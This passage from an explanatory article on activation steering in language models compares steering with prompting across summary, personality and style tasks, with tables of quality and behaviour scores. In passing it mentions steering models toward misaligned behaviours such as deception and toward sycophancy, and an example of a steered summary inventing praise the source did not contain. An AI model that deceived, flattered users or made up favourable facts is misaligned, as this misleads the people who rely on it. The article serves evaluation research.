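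Steering controlled the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading difficulty. Toxicity rose only at strengths of about 2 and above, where the output often repeated toxic words in a loop. For all properties, quality fell substantially beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that fit the vector, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it.

A sentiment score isn't enough to judge a steered summary, as one example about the airline Finnair shows. According to the unsteered summary, people had criticised Finnair on social media for its response to the loss of flight MH17. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers", which a sentiment classifier would count as a success.

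The next table shows how GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries at each strength of a vector for reading difficulty. Positive strengths should make the text simpler. All ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
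| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Simplicity reached its maximum at a steering strength of 0.5, where the text was as good as before. Raising the strength to 1.5 made the text no simpler and reduced fluency by almost a third. Someone tuning the strength on simplicity alone would have had no reason to choose 0.5 over 1.5.

Braun and colleagues found that prompting, which adds an instruction such as "using simple and easy to understand language", hardly affected quality. They conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in large ones. In Llama 1B, however, steering beat prompting on sentiment only at strength 2, where quality is at risk. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average summary scored −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with an instruction to be positive, 0.20 with steering at strength 1 and 0.79 with steering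 at strength 2.

Combining an instruction with steering worked best. In Gemma 12B, an instruction plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 did alone. At high strengths, the combination also made the damage to the text worse.

### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared a wider range of behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 vectors in five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and styles such as double spacing. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

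As steering strength increased, the behaviour score rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A multiple-choice margin could keep rising at strengths beyond that peak.

| Group | Steering | Prompting, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

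Bas and Novak infer that steering can amplify dispositions a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Their quality scores are also a reason for caution about the first two rows. Average relevance was 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting, while average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The steering averages cover all trials, including those at excessive strengths, so they probably understate what a well-chosen strength would achieve.

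The study also tested whether the separation between a vector's positive and negative training examples predicts its success. Across the 50 behaviours, this separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the behaviour score (p = 0.756). The 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

This seems to contradict the earlier multiple-choice study by Braun and colleagues, in which datasets with better-separated activations were easier to steer. The two studies may not have measured the same thing. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. Even if they used activations, a raw distance ignores spread. Two groups whose averages are 4 units apart are easy to separate if each has a spread of 1, but hard to separate if each has a spread of 8. The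 studies also used different outcomes, and separation could predict a change in margin without predicting a judge's rating of text. Until someone computes both outcomes for the same vectors, measuring separation does not adequately replace testing the text.

### From a general trait to a particular word

Success in free text also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of specificity. In one example, the target is to express autonomy (level 1), to do so by describing self-directed choices (level 2), or to include the word "self-authored" (level 3).

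GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The final score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2.0 instead of the ordinary average of 3.0, so a strong expression of the concept cannot make up for broken text.

In Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style, difference-in-means vectors scored 3.0 at level 1, 2.9 at level 2 and 0.09 at level 3. The unsteered model scored 0.07 at level 3, so steering had almost no effect there. Prompting with three examples scored between 3.0 and 3.2 at every level. Vectors that Xu and colleagues trained directly on preferred and rejected replies scored 1.9 at level 3, which is better than difference-in-means but well below prompting. A claim that a vector "controls autonomy" should therefore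 specify the level, because a vector can shift a reply's general attitude without controlling its wording.

### When multiple-choice tests are enough

Multiple-choice tests are more exact and take less work, which is the usual reply to these results. They need one run of the model per question and no judge, whereas scoring 918 replies with three judges takes 2,754 judgements. They can also detect changes too small to affect the text, and their fixed options let researchers separate a label from its letter.

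Multiple-choice results are enough for some purposes. If a model's task is to sort messages into a fixed list of categories, a test with the same labels and layout measures that behaviour directly. Such results are also enough for research into how steering changes option scores.

Multiple-choice tests are useful for narrowing down layers and steering strengths, but the setting with the highest score may not be the best for open-ended text, since it can also be the one that most affects which option letter the model picks. It is safer to keep several settings and compare them on written replies, scoring behaviour and text quality separately.

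Claims that steering makes a model refuse more or flatter less in conversation, or that it has no side effects, need evidence from written replies at the steering strength intended for use. In Llama-2-7B, the A/B questions showed no clear effect of the sycophancy vector, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the 1.74-point increase in the model's written replies.
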